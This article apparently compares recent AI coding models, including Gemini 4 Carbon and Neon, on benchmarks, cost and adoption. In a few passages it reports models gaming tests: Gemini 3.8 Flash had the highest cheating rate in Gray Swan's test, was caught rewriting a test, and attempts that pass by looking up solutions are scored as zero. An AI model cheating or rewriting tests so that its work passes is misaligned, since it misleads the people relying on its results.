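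Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people judge such tools, but an outside run supports its figures. Artificial Analysis ran the same 132 tasks three times each in its own harness and got 46% for Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra.

The result also helps explain Argon's fall on the Intelligence Index. By Cognition's scores, Argon trails GPT-6 Astra by 16.5 points on FrontierCode. FrontierCode makes up 15% of the index, so this gap accounts for about 2.5 of the seven points between them there.

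### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon the day after FrontierCode 2.0 came out. Levytam (2026) reported in *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* that the model went first to selected cybersecurity defenders and ranked first on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Carbon held the lead for less than two weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it had overtaken Carbon by the time Google opened Carbon to the public the next day, according to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026). Most customers therefore never had access to Carbon while it was the top model.

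Google DeepMind lists three coding tests in its results for Carbon:

| Model | SWE-sweep | FrontierSWE 2 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 9.6% | 61.2% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.5% | 65.5% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.6% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.9% | 56.3% | 52.0% |

Carbon was level with GPT-6 Astra on SWE-sweep, slightly behind on FrontierSWE 2 and ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The Terminal-Bench results are the most trustworthy, because Google took them from Artificial Analysis, which tested all five models itself.

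All five scores in that column match a whole number of passes out of 198, which would be three attempts at each of the test's 66 tasks. If there were 198 attempts, Carbon passed 129 and Opus 5.5 passed 118. Carbon's 5.6-point lead could be chance, because the 95% margin of error for the difference is about ±10 points even if the attempts are independent. Still, Google no longer had the 33-point deficit it had in September.

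The table's choice of rivals makes Carbon look slightly better by comparison. Google left out Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Artificial Analysis had already measured at 67% and 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Google DeepMind's table also still showed Fable 5.1 two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

### Gemini 4 Neon

Neon came out eight days after Carbon's public release. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) places Neon between Hydrogen and Carbon in Google's range, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Carbon costs $4 and $20 now that its introductory discount has ended.

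The cheaper model is also the better one at coding, at least on the Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Carbon 55 points and compares Neon with Anthropic's two strongest models:

| Model | Harness | Effort level | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Antigravity CLI | xhigh | 59 | $6.86 |
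| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | max | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Code | xhigh | 58 | $15.47 |

Google introduced "xhigh", an effort level above high, with Hydrogen. Fable 5.2 might score higher in this comparison at its max setting, which Artificial Analysis used on the overall index but not here.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, the current version of the index gives equal weight to FrontierCode 2.0 (132 tasks), Terminal-Bench 4.1 (66 tasks) and a set of 124 technical questions about code. Each agent attempts every task three times. Treating each attempt as an independent pass or fail gives a margin of error of about ±5 points for the difference between two models, so Neon's one-point lead is effectively a tie.

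Google's tie with Anthropic is a much better result than it had in October. Neon has probably improved a good deal on the loosely specified work that Argon did badly. FrontierCode 2.0, on which Argon scored 26%, makes up a third of the index. If Neon had scored the same, it would have needed to average about 75% on the other two tests to reach 59 overall, and Carbon had scored 65% on the previous version of one of them.

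Each model ran in its maker's own harness, so the comparison is also closer than most tests to what programmers buy. Artificial Analysis checks for cheating on FrontierCode and scores attempts that pass by looking up the solution as zero. That check matters for a Google model, even though Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gray Swan's test.

Google's cost advantage is smaller with Neon than it was in September. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost a fifth as much per DeepSWE task as Opus 5, while Neon costs a little over half as much per index task as Opus 5.5. The tests differ, but Google has clearly given up some of that advantage to get better results.

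Neon's savings come from its lower price. It wrote about 15% more output tokens per task than Carbon on the overall index, but still finished in about 21 minutes on average, compared with 36 for Carbon, because it generates them almost twice as fast.

### Comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra

Artificial Analysis compares Neon's coding score only with Anthropic's models, not with OpenAI's. The day before Neon's release, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained five points overall but nothing on the Coding Agent Index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol lost three points on the coding index because its answers to questions about code left out key facts. Still, at several of the two models' settings, no other model scored higher for the same cost.

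OpenAI's strongest model may therefore not be its strongest at coding. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), published by the research company SemiAnalysis on 26 November, is harsher. It describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model overall but "bad" at software engineering.

Their test, GDPx, has 206 very hard tasks in 11 fields. One is software engineering, and others, such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI research, also involve a lot of technical work. Google trailed on the full set:

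| Model | GDPx score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 10.1% |

If each model attempted every task once, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Carbon is just outside the 95% margin of error and Fable 5.2's lead is within it. But safety filters lowered the OpenAI and Anthropic models' scores by stopping them from finishing some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, so their advantage in ability is probably larger than the table shows.

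Kan and colleagues call Neon an impressive improvement but say people overrate it. They conclude that Google is still "decisively behind" in nearly every field they tested. Earlier in the year they had predicted that Gemini would fail, so they had less reason than most to flatter Google, but they admit that the prediction was wrong.

Neon did best on LiveBench 2.0, a test with seven parts, one of which is coding. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Neon scored 87.4% overall, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 with 84.9% each. These overall scores don't show which model led in coding. Neon cost $2.65 per successful task, compared with $9.85 for Fable 5.2 and $1.94 for Astra. Faisal dates the data to 6 November, before either Neon or Fable 5.2 came out. The date may refer to the set of questions, but the discrepancy is a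 reason to give the result less weight.

Together, these results put Google about level with Anthropic on tasks of the size the Coding Agent Index covers, but it trails both Anthropic and OpenAI on the hardest specialist work in GDPx. How Google compares with OpenAI on coding alone is less clear, because GPT-6.2 Astra seems weaker at coding than at other work.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash after Hydrogen

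Google still sells Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen has taken over its role as Google's main model for agentic work. In September, Google Cloud called 3.8 Flash its "primary agentic workhorse". In November, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called the new model "our daily driver for agentic workflows".

TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) describes Hydrogen as the successor to the Flash line and reports Google's claim that it is 2.5 times faster than 3.8 Flash. Once the two models cost the same in January, customers will need a specific reason to stay with 3.8 Flash, such as software they have already tested with it.

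Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's newest general coding model for four weeks, until Argon took its place. Google replaced Argon with Neon in the Gemini app five weeks after opening Argon to the public.

### Evidence on which tools programmers use

Test results do not show which developers have switched tools. Keith Zhai, a founder, said in April that Silicon Valley engineers often did not mention Google, but one founder's impression is weak evidence of market share.

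Google's own figures do not establish where it stands in AI coding. The developer and token totals it reported in July cover everything developers do with its models, including chatbots and document processing, and predate both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4. Its November figure for Antigravity counts its own non-engineering staff, who are not customers and presumably are mostly not professional programmers.

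Accounts from inside Google conflict, as they did before the release of 3.8 Flash. Tulsee Doshi, head of Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Mills that many employees relied on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems. On the same day, Bloomberg reported that some employees had found the model lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate. Both accounts can be true, since Google has tens of thousands of engineers, and neither includes numbers.

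Even good usage figures would need careful interpretation, because different measures can give different results. Token counts, for example, are higher for models that write more. If every Carbon customer switched to Neon for the same work, Google's token output would rise by about 15% with no new customers.

Spending, by contrast, understates how much a cheap model is used. For example, if programmers gave Neon and Opus 5.5 the same number of tasks, at the costs Artificial Analysis measured, Google would have half of the work but only 35% of the money (6.86 / (6.86 + 12.61)). Surveys that ask only which tools people have used count someone who tried Antigravity once the same as someone who works in it all day.

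### Why a better model may not win users quickly

Google could match its rivals' models and still take months to win their customers, partly because programmers are used to the agents they already have. A programmer who has used Claude Code for a year knows how much detail to put in a request and which mistakes to look for. They have to learn this again with a new agent, so the first weeks may go worse even if the model is better.

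Kan and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra extremely unpleasant to use, although it came first in their test. They think people on social media are enthusiastic about Neon more because it is agreeable than because it is capable. If they are right, this helps Google with everyday programmers but hurts it with customers whose problems need the strongest model. It is also another reason to be cautious about the preference Google's engineers expressed in Jetski.

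The harness can tie a customer to a supplier more firmly than the model does. A company may have written instruction files for its codebase, set permissions and connected the agent to its test servers and bug tracker, and it would have to redo much of that work to move to Antigravity. Google is trying to make the move worthwhile with new features. Franzen reports that it is previewing one in which a team of agents divides up a project and checks each other's work.

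If a hypothetical company's 100 programmers each cost $60 an hour and lose 16 hours to switching from Opus 5.5 to Neon, the switch costs $96,000. Neon saves $5.75 on a task of the size in the Coding Agent Index, so the company would have to complete about 16,700 such tasks to recover that cost. This would take nearly seven working weeks at 500 tasks a day.

Seven weeks is a long time in this market. First place on the Intelligence Index changed three times between the start of September and 10 November, from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, then to Carbon, then to Fable 5.2. A company that expects its current supplier to catch up next month can reasonably stay with it, especially if the supplier also cuts its prices.

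Contracts and security rules also slow companies' switching to a new coding tool. Large companies often agree on prices for a year and review a tool before letting it read private code. Google, for example, bans competing coding tools internally, and other companies may have approved only Claude Code or Codex.

Google also has a problem with trust. It promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and never released it, and the model it released in September had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The later models cheat much less, but a company that caught 3.8 Flash rewriting a test may not try Gemini again for some time. Frequent releases can also put customers off. A team that tested and adopted Argon in October had two newer and stronger Google models to consider by late November.

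Programmers whose editor offers models from several companies can switch easily, however. They can choose a different model from a menu, keep their harness, and switch back if they are disappointed. Google may therefore gain users through other companies' tools sooner than through Antigravity. That would bring in revenue, but the company that runs the tool would see more of how programmers work than Google would.

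Google has begun to offer a discount in exchange for the feedback that Pichai said it lacked. TrustList reports that Google is testing an invitation-only "Contributor" price for Hydrogen. Customers pay half the standard rate and let Google use their requests to improve its products. An online shop that accepted would save money on each bug fix, and Google could learn from the fixes that went wrong.
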